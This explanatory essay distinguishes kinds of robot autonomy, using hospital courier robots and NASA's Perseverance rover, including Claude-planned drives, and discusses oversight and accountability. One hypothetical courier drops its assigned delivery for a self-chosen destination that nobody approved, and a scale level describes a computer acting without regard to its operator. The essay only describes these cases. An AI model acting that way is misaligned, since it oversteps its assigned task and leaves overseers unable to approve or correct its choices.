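# Following a plan, weighing risk and deciding: what kinds of autonomy deployed robots have, and who answers for them

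## Plans, risk checks and decisions: the basic terms

An autonomous robot is a machine that does physical work without a person steering it from moment to moment. Driverless taxis, warehouse carts, survey drones and planetary rovers are all called autonomous robots. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines autonomy in its robotics vocabulary as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, researchers who study how people and robots interact mostly use a similar measure, the extent to which a robot runs without continuous supervision.

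Both definitions depend on a person being absent, but neither specifies what the robot does without one. It may follow a route that a technician drew, work out which corridor is safe, or drop one job in favour of another. These differences matter after an accident, because people want to know who made the choice that led to the harm.

Hospital courier robots are a convenient example because their job is simple and many are already in use. Moxi, made by the American company Diligent Robotics, had reportedly completed more than 1.25 million deliveries in more than 25 hospitals by 2025. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, the review that gives this figure, also cautions that much of the evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories consists of pilots and vendors' case studies.

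### How a courier gets to the ward

Suppose a courier robot's goal is to deliver antibiotics from the pharmacy to Ward 6. Its plan is its route through the corridors and the lift, fixed before it sets off. It also has constraints, which are limits it must respect whatever the plan, such as keeping out of the operating theatres.

To carry out the job, the robot repeatedly senses its surroundings, plans a movement, acts, and monitors whether the result matches the one expected. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call this the See-Think-Act cycle in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course. The name doesn't list monitoring separately, but monitoring connects each cycle to the next by providing new information.

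*Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot* (Dei, Gandah and colleagues, 2026) describes HOSBOT, a courier robot tested in three European hospitals, which shows the loop in practice. Its software uses a laser scanner and a depth camera to locate the robot on a map to within a few centimetres. One planner draws a route across the whole map, on which people have marked the forbidden areas by hand. Another planner works out the next stretch of movement, and a controller turns that into wheel speeds. The software keeps a buffer around obstacles of half a metre on the large map and 0.8 metres close to the robot, where the sensors may have detected only part of a table leg. It adds a person or a piece of equipment to the large map only if the obstruction lasts for a set time, so a nurse walking past changes the robot's path for a moment, while a bed left in the corridor can change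 its whole route.

A robot usually has several plans at once, and they last for different lengths of time. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second while its flight controller runs about 200 times a second. Someone who reports that a robot "changed its plan" could mean a swerve of a few centimetres or a different destination.

Some robots work with very little planning. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, Ronald Arkin and others built machines that linked sensors directly to actions, sometimes with no internal map. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes how many later designs added a planner on top of these direct links. The loop is best read as a list of jobs the robot has to do, not necessarily with a separate component for each.

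### One courier in three versions

The simplest courier is a plan-following robot. It carries out its plan as given and at most stops when something goes wrong. If a linen trolley blocks the corridor, it halts and waits for someone to move the trolley. Engineers call this a protective stop. The robot stops moving but keeps its program and can resume.

A hospital in Qingdao, China, runs something close to this, using robots to carry infusions to the wards (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*). Staff load the boxes and enter the destination on a screen, and the robot then follows preprogrammed routes in what Xu and colleagues call an autonomous delivery. It rides lifts, passes through doors and recharges itself. If it strays from its path or breaks down, or if the lift fails, people deliver the infusions by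 hand. The robots ran without incident for the three months that Xu and colleagues observed. The word "autonomous" is fair under the ISO definition, but people made the important choices about each trip before the robot moved.

A more capable courier robot assesses risk as it travels. It estimates how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, then uses the estimate to choose whether to continue, change course, stop or ask for help. For example, it takes a different corridor if the one ahead is crowded.

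The arithmetic behind such a detour can be simple. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives every move between two places in a health facility a probability of meeting obstacles or staff on the way, and the planner trades that risk against efficiency. In a simplified version, the robot scores each route as its length plus a weight times its risk, and takes the route with the lowest score. Say the direct corridor is 60 metres long with a risk of 0.4, and the detour is 90 metres long with a risk of 0.05. With a weight of 50, the corridor scores 80 and the detour 92.5, so the robot takes the corridor. With a weight of 100, the scores are 100 and 95, so it takes the detour. The choice switches at a weight of about 86. Only the weight differs between the two cases, and the engineer who set it, probably months earlier, decided how much delay a safer trip is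 worth.

Simulations suggest that planning with a risk map is worth the extra work. *Layered Risk Mapping for Autonomous Patient Transport in Expeditionary Medical Facilities* (2026) compares versions of a self-driving wheelchair in a simulated field hospital. One version only reacts to obstacles as they appear, and the others plan with a risk map. The versions with a risk map entered dangerous zones less often but made modest detours.

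Stopping is not always the cautious option either, because a robot standing still in a narrow corridor can block a stretcher. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates this case with stretchers that fill the corridor and approach at 3.0 metres per second. The robot has no room to squeeze past them and, with a top speed of 2.85 metres per second, cannot outrun them. It can turn into a side room, let them pass and then carry on, which takes it far from its original path but leaves its goal unchanged.

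In the last version of the example, the courier robot changes its goal. It is carrying antibiotics for Ward 6 and a clotting drug due at an operating theatre by evening. After a message about heavy bleeding in that theatre appears on the hospital network, the robot postpones the Ward 6 delivery and heads for the theatre, though nobody has told it to. This may be an independent decision, meaning a choice the robot makes that no person made, approved or fixed in advance. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what else such a decision requires.

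The phrase "fixed in advance" excludes much behaviour that looks independent to an onlooker. When HOSBOT's battery falls to around 10 per cent, the fleet software immediately orders the robot to the nearest charging station. The robot's task changes without anyone stepping in, but the software is applying a rule that engineers wrote. Similarly, if the hospital had given the courier a table that ranked bleeding patients above routine antibiotics, the courier would be applying that table when it went to the theatre. The trip could count as a decision only if no such rule settled the case.

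In the hospital systems in this literature, individual robots mostly do not choose their own tasks. Staff enter HOSBOT's missions on a tablet, and the fleet software picks a robot by distance, battery charge and suitability for the job. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulate a dispatcher that gives each transport request to either a robot or a human porter, using written rules about deadlines, lift queues and available staff. They point out that a robot that can steer around obstacles still needs something to assign it a task, just as a vehicle on a prescribed route does.

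### Five questions inside one word

"Autonomous" can therefore be an answer to at least five different questions. For the three imagined couriers the answers come out like this:

| Question | Fixed-route courier | Rerouting courier | Task-changing courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | A pharmacist | A pharmacist | A pharmacist, then the robot |
| Who wrote the plan? | A technician | Planning software | Planning software |
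| Who may change it during the trip? | Staff only | The robot, for the route | The robot, for the route and the destination |
| Who approved it? | The hospital, route by route | The hospital approved the software and the forbidden areas, but no single route | Nobody approved the new destination |
| Who can stop it? | Anyone near the stop button | Anyone near the stop button | Anyone near the stop button |

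The bottom row is the same in every column. HOSBOT's emergency stop overrides every active or waiting command, and a hospital could fit the same button to a robot that chose its own errands. A stop button is worth having, but we can tell little from it about how much a robot decides for itself.

The question about who wrote the plan causes the most confusion. Suppose the hospital replaces its technician with an AI model, which drafts all the fixed routes overnight. The courier loads them in the morning, follows them, and halts at the linen trolley as before. One entry in the table has changed, but the robot has no more freedom. Conversely, a programmer could write the task-changing courier's software by hand, with no machine learning in it. From a news report that "AI planned the route", a reader therefore learns who wrote the plan, but not the answers to the other four questions. A draft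 revision of ISO's robotics vocabulary (2025) reflects this distinction by defining task planning to include plans that a user makes as well as those the system makes. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) likewise separates autonomy from artificial intelligence, and lists goal selection, motion planning, hazard assessment and plan execution as distinct functions.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have more of one than the other. NASA tightly controlled the early Mars rovers, for example, although they could have done more alone. The opposite mismatch, a lot of freedom and too little competence, is more dangerous.

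### Automation and autonomy

Roboticists conventionally distinguish automation from autonomy. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) describes automation as a process that follows rules its designers fixed beforehand for every input they anticipated. An autonomous system achieves a given goal within a set of limits, without an explicit rule for each situation it may meet. According to *Automation and Autonomy* (Murphy, 2019), the teaching slides for a robotics textbook, automation means executing plans in a world where the designers have modelled everything relevant, while autonomy means generating, monitoring and changing plans in a world they could model only in part.

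A welding robot in a car factory is the standard example of automation. It may well use feedback to correct its arm, as Gammelli and colleagues note, but engineers have arranged the whole workspace so that it rarely encounters anything unexpected. Gammelli and colleagues treat autonomy as the subset of automation that involves active decision-making.

In this usage, the courier robot that follows a fixed route is automated and the one that reroutes is autonomous, even though a pharmacist gave it its goal. Autonomy in the engineering sense doesn't require a robot to have a will of its own. Murphy adds that a robot can adapt and replan but "cannot go beyond what it was programmed to do", and that this autonomy is not the political kind. ISO's draft gives an even more modest example of a robot in autonomous mode, a service robot waiting for a command.

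Definitions of autonomy vary, though, and Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz collect several conflicting ones in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. Some researchers say an autonomous robot can take orders, as long as the orders don't specify the steps. Others treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and some reserve the word for machines that generate their own goals. An engineer and a lawyer can therefore easily misunderstand each other. The engineer calls the rerouting courier autonomous but not the fixed-route one, while someone worried about machines making decisions may mean only the task-changing courier.

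### Overseeing a robot and answering for it

Oversight is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what a robot does, in time for it to matter. In its two main forms, a person either approves each action before it happens or supervises, letting the robot proceed while keeping the power to intervene. A well-known scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which *Autonomy* reproduces, puts the two next to each other: at one step the computer acts if a human approves, and at the next the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. The difference matters when the person doesn't respond. If the nurse who should approve a detour is busy with a patient, a courier robot that needs approval stays where it is, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead.

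Supervision also depends on attention and speed. The Qingdao robots travel at up to two metres per second, so if a supervisor takes five seconds to notice a problem and press a button, the robot may have travelled ten metres. Murphy notes that people expect a human to take over when something goes wrong, but that human may be unable to react fast enough or understand what the robot has been doing. Assigning someone to supervise a robot provides oversight only if that person can change the outcome.

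Three further terms, accountability, responsibility and liability, concern what happens after a decision, and writers often confuse them. OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* notes that they are related but different, and that their meanings vary between languages and cultures. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2022) finds that usage of "accountability" varies widely even among specialists.

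Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) bases its definition on answerability, which requires both someone with recognised authority to ask questions and limits on the power of whoever must answer them. Legal liability is narrower. It means that a court or other authority can order someone to pay compensation or impose a penalty on them. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit, which usually depends on what they knew and could control.

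The duty to explain, the duty to pay and the blame can each fall on a different party after the same accident. Suppose the courier robot reroutes around a crowd, takes a quiet corridor and knocks over a patient coming out of a side door. The hospital's management owes the family an explanation. Under some legal rules, the hospital or the manufacturer may have to pay even if everyone took reasonable care. Blame might fall on an engineer who knew about the side door but left it off the risk map, or on nobody. Bradshaw and colleagues exclude the robot itself, because they hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate to a machine.

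## The Perseverance rover: one robot, several kinds of autonomy

A single robot can follow a plan in one part of its work and change the plan in another. NASA's Perseverance rover is a well-documented case. The car-sized, six-wheeled rover landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. Nobody can steer it live, because a radio signal from Earth may take twenty minutes to arrive. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California send it a plan for one or more Martian days, called sols, and learn afterwards how it went.

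Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* attributes the rover's autonomy to three programs. AutoNav steers it around obstacles, the On Board Planner schedules its activities, and AEGIS picks targets for one of its instruments. In December 2025, an AI model on Earth also planned two of its drives. Each of the four makes a different kind of decision that people at JPL would otherwise make.

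### Claude's two drives

Perseverance drove 210 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on 8 December 2025 and another 246 metres on 10 December. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, had written the waypoints for both drives. Waypoints are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first drives on another world that AI had planned. Human planners had done the job for the previous 28 years, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

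Claude planned the rover's route on Earth, before the rover moved. It analysed pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then drew a continuous path with waypoints.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the procedure in more detail. A single prompt wasn't enough, so JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised its draft, suggested revisions and adjusted the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a specialised programming language that dates from an earlier rover mission.

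A model that reviews its own draft can catch a waypoint too close to a boulder it has already identified, but it can't correct for something missing from its images. The engineers had ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor, but sand is a serious hazard. Spirit, one of Perseverance's predecessors, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

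JPL's account differs a little. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which seems inconsistent with the fact that only the engineers saw the ground-level images. JPL also says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That may be true of Claude's draft, but people gave Claude background material and edited the final route.

Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL presents this check as a way to ensure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic emphasises that it predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. Neither breaks down the 500,000 figure, so we can't tell from it how many hazards the simulation examined or how close the route came to any of them. The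 team uses the same simulation every day, so the check wasn't a special precaution against AI.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. They base this estimate on two drives, and neither organisation has compared Claude's routes with those human planners drew over the same ground.

Claude did the job of the technician who draws the courier's route, and had no further part in the drives once the commands left Earth. A different program, AutoNav, did the steering. In JPL's animation of the 10 December trip, the black lines fanning out in front of the rover mark the paths its own software was comparing as it drove. JPL's map of that day shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

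### How AutoNav picks a path

People plan the general route, and AutoNav chooses the path around individual rocks from one waypoint to the next. This helped Perseverance cross Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, in around a third of the time other NASA rovers would have taken, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

The part of AutoNav that selects paths is called Enhanced Navigation, or ENav. It looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. It starts by making a height map, a grid that records how high the ground is at each point. The rover takes a picture with each of two side-by-side cameras. A rock appears in a slightly different position in each picture, and the size of the shift gives its distance. Software turns many such distances into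 the map.

ENav then lays a fixed set of possible arcs and turns over the map. According to JPL, these branch into hundreds of candidate paths. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) explains how ENav quickly ranks them. ENav estimates how long each path would take to reach the goal, adds a penalty for rough ground, and sorts the paths by the total, lowest first.

The slow part is the hazard check, in which a program called Approximate Clearance Evaluation calculates whether the rover could follow a path without, for example, scraping its underside or dropping a wheel too far. Because the wheels may slip, their exact positions can't be predicted, so the program draws a box around all the places each wheel could be after about a metre of driving. When more slip is expected, the boxes are bigger and so more likely to contain a rock or a hole.

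Checking every path this way would take too long on the rover's old-fashioned processor, so ENav starts at the top of its sorted list. Suppose it has a quota of three checks, and the four best paths would take 60, 70, 75 and 90 seconds. The 60-second path fails because a rock would touch the rover's belly. The 70-second path passes and the 75-second path fails. ENav has met its quota and found a safe path, so it takes the 70-second path without checking the fourth. If all three had failed, it would have continued down the list. If it finds no acceptable path, the drive ends with a "no path" fault.

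The courier robot in the earlier example traded risk against delay, but ENav's hazard check allows little of this. In the formula that Daftry and colleagues use, a path's total cost is the weighted sum of its goal cost and its collision cost. If the terrain is known exactly, the collision cost is zero for a clear path and infinite for a blocked one, so a blocked path always has a higher total cost than a clear one, however much time it would save.

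The rover does all this while moving. Its predecessor Curiosity had to stop, take pictures, process them and then drive a short step, which cut its speed to 11.3 metres an hour with all its vision software running. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes how Perseverance plans its next step, typically a metre long, during the current one. The newest pictures in its map are therefore slightly out of date, so the software has to predict where the rover will be when the current step ends. Just before the next step begins, the software checks the chosen path again with a better estimate of the rover's position.

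When Daftry and colleagues wrote, human drivers were still well ahead on difficult ground. In their simulator, ENav succeeded on all the easy terrain but only 69.9 per cent of the complex terrain. They proposed adding a neural network that predicts which paths are likely to be clear, so that ENav checks those first. This raised success on complex terrain slightly, to 72.5 per cent, and cut the number of hazard checks from 377 to 283. The network would give the rover no new freedom, because it changes only the order of the search and every path must still pass the original check before the rover takes it.

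### How much of the driving is autonomous?

The rover has several drive modes, which determine what it may do about an obstacle, and human planners pick the mode. Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance it had covered in each mode up to sol 1710, the day after the second of Claude's drives:

| Drive mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
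| UNGUARDED | Follows the path sent from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.42% |
| GUARDED | Checks the terrain and stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.61% |
| AVOID_ALL | Checks the terrain and steers around obstacles and forbidden areas | 31,857 m | 75.28% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers around forbidden areas only | 0 m | 0% |

The shares add up to 99.31 per cent. Maimone and colleagues don't explain the missing 0.69 per cent, which is about 290 metres of the 42.3-kilometre total.

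Perseverance follows a plan in UNGUARDED and GUARDED modes, like the courier that halts at the linen trolley, but in AVOID_ALL mode it is more like the courier that finds another corridor.

Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover did over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, which doesn't obviously fit their table. They don't say how they counted this, but an earlier paper by many of the same engineers does. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) counts three kinds of driving as autonomous: AVOID_ALL, GUARDED, and UNGUARDED with terrain mapping switched on. By sol 1265 these made up 75.08, 0.61 and 15.31 per cent of the distance, or 91 per cent altogether.

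The 15.31 per cent is surprising to include because, on those stretches, the rover's software mapped the terrain but the rover ignored the map and followed the path from Earth. The "over 90 per cent" in the later paper was probably calculated by the same rule. If so, mapping must have been on for at least 14 of the 23 percentage points of UNGUARDED driving, but Maimone and colleagues don't publish that split.

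*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives an older, more carefully worded figure. The team used AutoNav to "evaluate" 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. Software can evaluate the ground without influencing where the rover goes.

Perseverance was free to choose its own path for 75 per cent of the distance it covered. Adding the stretches where it could stop itself but not steer raises this to about 76 per cent. The figure of over 90 per cent measures how much of the route its software examined.

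Even the 75 per cent reflects a human preference, because planners could have chosen a different mode. Verma and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that planners often choose AVOID_ALL because it is about as fast as the alternatives. It averaged about 93 metres an hour up to sol 1710, compared with 82 for UNGUARDED driving. On sol 1540 (19 June 2025) the rover set a one-day record of 411.7 metres, 403 of them in AVOID_ALL mode.

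### The On Board Planner

Driving competes with drilling, photography and other work for the rover's time and battery charge. Until October 2023, operators on Earth fixed the timetable. They couldn't predict exactly how long each activity would take or how cold the motors would be, so they left generous margins. If a drive finished early, the rover sat idle until the next activity was due. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of Curiosity in which activities used on average 28 per cent less than their allotted resources.

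With the On Board Planner, which took over on 5 October 2023, operators send a list of activities instead of a fixed timetable. They give each activity a priority and a time window, and they can make one depend on another, for example by requiring pictures of the parking spot to come after the drive. They also set limits such as a minimum battery charge. The planner goes down the list in order of priority and puts each activity in a slot that satisfies all the constraints. It never moves an activity once it is placed. This may produce a worse schedule than a fuller search would, but it leaves computing power for the rest of the rover's software.

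A second component adjusts the schedule as the day goes on. It can start an activity early if the previous one has finished, or delay it if a motor is still too cold. Larger surprises, such as a failed activity, trigger a new round of scheduling. The planner also sets when the rover sleeps, wakes up and heats its equipment.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 rounds of scheduling per sol, with a mean of about 16. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives consistent totals of 10,688 rounds over 656 sols, or 16.3 per sol. Chien's 2026 conference talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, is referring to these rounds when it describes the rover as revising its schedule 16 times a day. Some rounds may change very little, because a timer can start one even when nothing has gone wrong.

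The planner went through a long trial, starting in October 2021, before it took control. In one test that Parjan and Gaines describe, the planner had five activities, A to E. C could run only if A succeeded and B finished. D needed C to have either finished or dropped out of the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. An engineer made A fail on purpose. The planner correctly removed C and still ran D and E. Without the "or dropped out" condition, one failure could have cancelled the rest of the day's work.

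The testers couldn't try every possible schedule, because small differences in temperature or timing lead to different outcomes. They mostly tested one function at a time, in simulators that ran faster than real time. They then added real plans from the rover's earlier work on Mars, converted to the new format. They tested the whole system on a near-identical rover on Earth, then ran three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff took a training course before the switch.

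Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign covered 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests, and that the team found and resolved 57 anomalies. Reich and Chien list 182 test cases in 35 groups, 139 requirements and software guidelines passed, and 59 problem reports, plus six anomalies that appeared only in flight. Neither pair explains the differences, which may come from counting at different dates or sorting the requirements differently. No problem in flight has forced the team to return to fixed timetables.

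The main benefit so far is less waste. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Verma and colleagues (2025) estimate that in its first year the planner saved about 10 per cent of all the electricity from the rover's nuclear generator. The rover couldn't use about half of this saving, largely because the forecasts people made on the ground were still too cautious. Starting drives earlier or finishing them later added nearly 800 metres over the same year. When two attempts to collect a sample failed, on sols 942 and 947, the planner cancelled the heating and waking time for everything that depended on them, which saved nearly 40 per cent of a full battery charge each time.

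Operators can also send optional activities, which run only if the rover has spare time and energy. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien (2025) found that 96 per cent of these ran, adding about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities. He didn't compare this with a rover on a fixed timetable, whose operators might have fitted some of the same activities into the ordinary plan. All these estimates come from people who built the planner or work with it, but they consistently suggest a gain, and the mechanism is simple enough that this is likely to be real.

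The planner works from requests that scientists send from Earth. It can move a request, or drop it when the constraints leave no room, but it doesn't add new investigations.

### AEGIS and the choice of targets

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) has more influence over what the rover investigates. The program searches the rover's wide-angle pictures to find targets for SuperCam, an instrument that examines rocks from a distance. Scientists set the criteria for a good target in advance.

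If the scientists ask for large, pale rocks, AEGIS finds the rocks in view when the rover reaches a new place, ranks them by size and paleness, and points the instrument at the best match. The scientists get a measurement without waiting for the pictures, choosing a rock and sending a command.

AEGIS is the rover's closest system to the courier that changes its own destination, because it selects rocks that nobody on Earth has seen or approved. But it selects them using a rule that scientists fixed, like the courier's ranking table, so whether the choice counts as an independent decision depends on how we read "fixed in advance".

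### Limits that people set

AutoNav checks whether a path is safe, but people define what counts as safe. For a long drive, they mark waypoints, keep-in zones and keep-out zones on orbital images. The rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain as it drives, so its software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones. Eventually this rules out every path, and the drive ends early.

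JPL's remedy, Global Localization, compares the rover's pictures with an orbital map and cuts the uncertainty about its position to a metre or two. The full procedure first succeeded on sol 1762 (2 February 2026). It lets the rover regain some of the space it had lost to that uncertainty, but people still draw the zones it must stay within.

Engineers also decide how steep a slope AutoNav may plan to cross. When Perseverance landed, the limit was 16 degrees, which Maimone and colleagues trace to the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand dunes. This cautious limit caused little trouble on the flat crater floor. But on sol 1096 (20 March 2024), the rover reached steeper and rockier ground where AutoNav repeatedly failed to find a path. For two months people planned each drive themselves, only as far as they could safely see. Those drives averaged 43 metres, down from about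 130 with AutoNav.

The team raised the limit to 20 degrees on sol 1124. After running thousands of simulated drives, they raised it to 24 degrees on sol 1246, as the rover started to climb towards the crater rim. They also reduced the clearance that AutoNav requires under the rover's belly from 25 centimetres to 20. Verma and colleagues (2025) maintain that the changes didn't increase the risk to the vehicle. A separate cutoff, which stayed at 25 degrees throughout, stops the drive if the rover's sensors measure too much tilt, whatever AutoNav predicted.

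The rover's engineers decided to let AutoNav accept steeper ground, with no change to the cameras. An 18-degree slope that AutoNav had to reject in March 2024 would have passed the tilt test by the end of April.

Under the new limit, AutoNav stopped reporting that it had no path, but between sols 1251 and 1264 four out of five drives ended early because the wheels were slipping too much. The team responded by choosing a slip prediction to suit each region of terrain. This would allow AutoNav to keep driving with up to 80 per cent slip, instead of the previous 60 per cent.

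For one drive, planners switched off a standard protection. Perseverance measures how far it has actually moved by comparing successive pictures of the ground. This technique, called visual odometry, shows when the wheels are turning without moving the rover forward. Near the top of the rover's climb, the ground was so featureless that the software often couldn't match the pictures, and repeated failures to match them ended the drives on sols 1339 and 1342.

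For the drive on sol 1347 (3 December 2024), the planners disabled the protection that would normally have stopped the rover after these failures, and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They judged that the rover could keep going because the ground in this area had proved firm and, according to its design specifications, it could still free itself after its wheels had turned through 20 metres without moving it forward. The measurements kept failing for the first 26 metres, then returned to normal when the rover reached more varied terrain. Maimone and colleagues report no harm from the drive.

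People's judgement about risk can also turn out badly. On sol 1456, operators noticed that a rock was too uneven to meet their guidelines for placing the drill. The scientists were keen on the rock, so the team accepted the risk. The drill's supports slipped early on, the operation stopped, and the rover never got the cleaned patch of rock the team wanted.

### The five questions for each system

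The questions about the hospital couriers have different answers for each of the rover's systems:

| Question | Claude's waypoints | AutoNav | On Board Planner | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The mission team | Whoever wrote the waypoints | Scientists and engineers | Scientists |
| Who wrote the plan? | Claude, with engineers' edits | AutoNav, step by step | The planner, from a list that people sent | AEGIS, by applying scientists' criteria |
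| Who may change it during the task? | People, at the next contact | AutoNav, for the path between waypoints | The planner, for timing and for dropping activities | AEGIS, for the choice of target |
| Who approved it? | JPL's engineers approved the waypoints | Engineers approved the software, limits and drive mode, but no single path | Operators approved the activities and constraints, but no single schedule | Scientists approved the criteria, but no single target |
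| Who can stop it? | Engineers before sending, then automatic cutoffs | Automatic cutoffs | Automatic cutoffs, or people at the next contact | People, at the next contact |

Claude's output received the closest human review of the four, even though it made headlines. Engineers could look at every waypoint before the rover moved. AutoNav, a much older system with no language model, picks paths that nobody sees until the rover has driven them.

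The table also shows that one system's goal can be a step in another system's plan. Claude's waypoints were steps towards the mission team's destination, and each one was a goal for AutoNav. A report that a rover "chose its own route to the goal" could therefore describe a few metres between two waypoints or a journey of several hundred metres.

The biggest difference from the hospital is in the bottom row, because nobody can walk up to Perseverance and press a button. If signals took twenty minutes each way and an engineer sent a stop command as soon as a picture showed trouble, the command would arrive forty minutes after the rover took the picture. At AutoNav's average speed, the rover would have driven another 62 metres by then. Any quick stop therefore depends on limits that people set beforehand, such as the 25-degree tilt cutoff, which the rover's software checks eight times a second.

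## The view that autonomy is a matter of degree

Many engineers prefer to measure autonomy by how little human involvement a robot needs. This gives a single scale, instead of the table of five questions and four systems used to describe Perseverance. A robot steered by joystick is at the bottom of the scale, and one that can work for weeks without human contact is near the top. On this view, following a plan, weighing risk and choosing a task differ in degree, not in kind.

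This measure has the advantage of being observable. A hospital can count how often its staff rescue a courier robot, or how many robots one supervisor looks after, without inspecting the software or defining what a decision is. Spacecraft engineers write similar numbers into their requirements. ECSS (2025), the European body that sets standards for space projects, requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without ground contact for a period set by each mission. For deep-space missions, this is typically ten days plus the longest time for which the Sun interrupts the radio link. A craft that can operate alone for thirty days is more autonomous than one that can do so for ten, in a sense that is hard to dispute, and operators can use the number to help decide how many people they need on shift.

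Another argument for this view is that autonomy can increase in small steps. Suppose engineers let the fixed-route courier swerve ten centimetres around a trolley, then a metre, then use a parallel corridor, then a different lift. Each change removes one reason for the robot to call for help, and none is obviously the point at which it starts to decide. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) describes autonomy as "a continuous sliding scale" from the automation of repetitive tasks to complete autonomy, and compares it to the way a newborn grows into an independent adult. The argument makes it plausible that autonomy grows gradually, but it doesn't establish that autonomy is a single quantity, because small steps can increase different kinds of control. Letting the courier use another lift gives it more control over its route, whereas letting it skip a ward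 gives it some control over its goal.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers to see how researchers use the word "autonomy" and found 235 that stated or implied a definition. In 178 of these, about three quarters, the definition concerned how little a human operator does while the robot runs.

### Ten levels of authority

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It ranks ten ways of dividing authority between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the wording that became standard after 2000, with a courier robot at a crowded corridor as the example:

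| Level | What the computer does | The courier at a crowded corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A nurse works out a detour and steers |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen lists every other route |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists three routes |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends the east lift |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot waits for the nurse to press "yes" |
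| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The robot leaves in ten seconds unless she presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot takes the detour and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The nurse has to look up the detour |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer selects the event for reporting | The nurse hears only about detours that the software flags |
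| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The nurse has no say and may hear nothing |

The steps aren't all the same kind. Levels 2 to 4 are about who comes up with the options, and levels 5 and 6 are about permission. From level 7 to level 9, the robot takes the same detour, and only how much the nurse finds out changes. That matters for oversight, but a robot at level 9 has no more freedom of movement than one at level 7.

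Under the 1978 wording of level 10, the computer also decided whether to do the job at all. No lower level included that power, which is the closest to choosing a goal.

### The driving levels

For cars, the usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It grades "driving automation", a term its committee prefers to "autonomy", from Level 0 to Level 5. The level depends mostly on who does the driving from moment to moment, including watching the road, and who takes over when the system can't continue.

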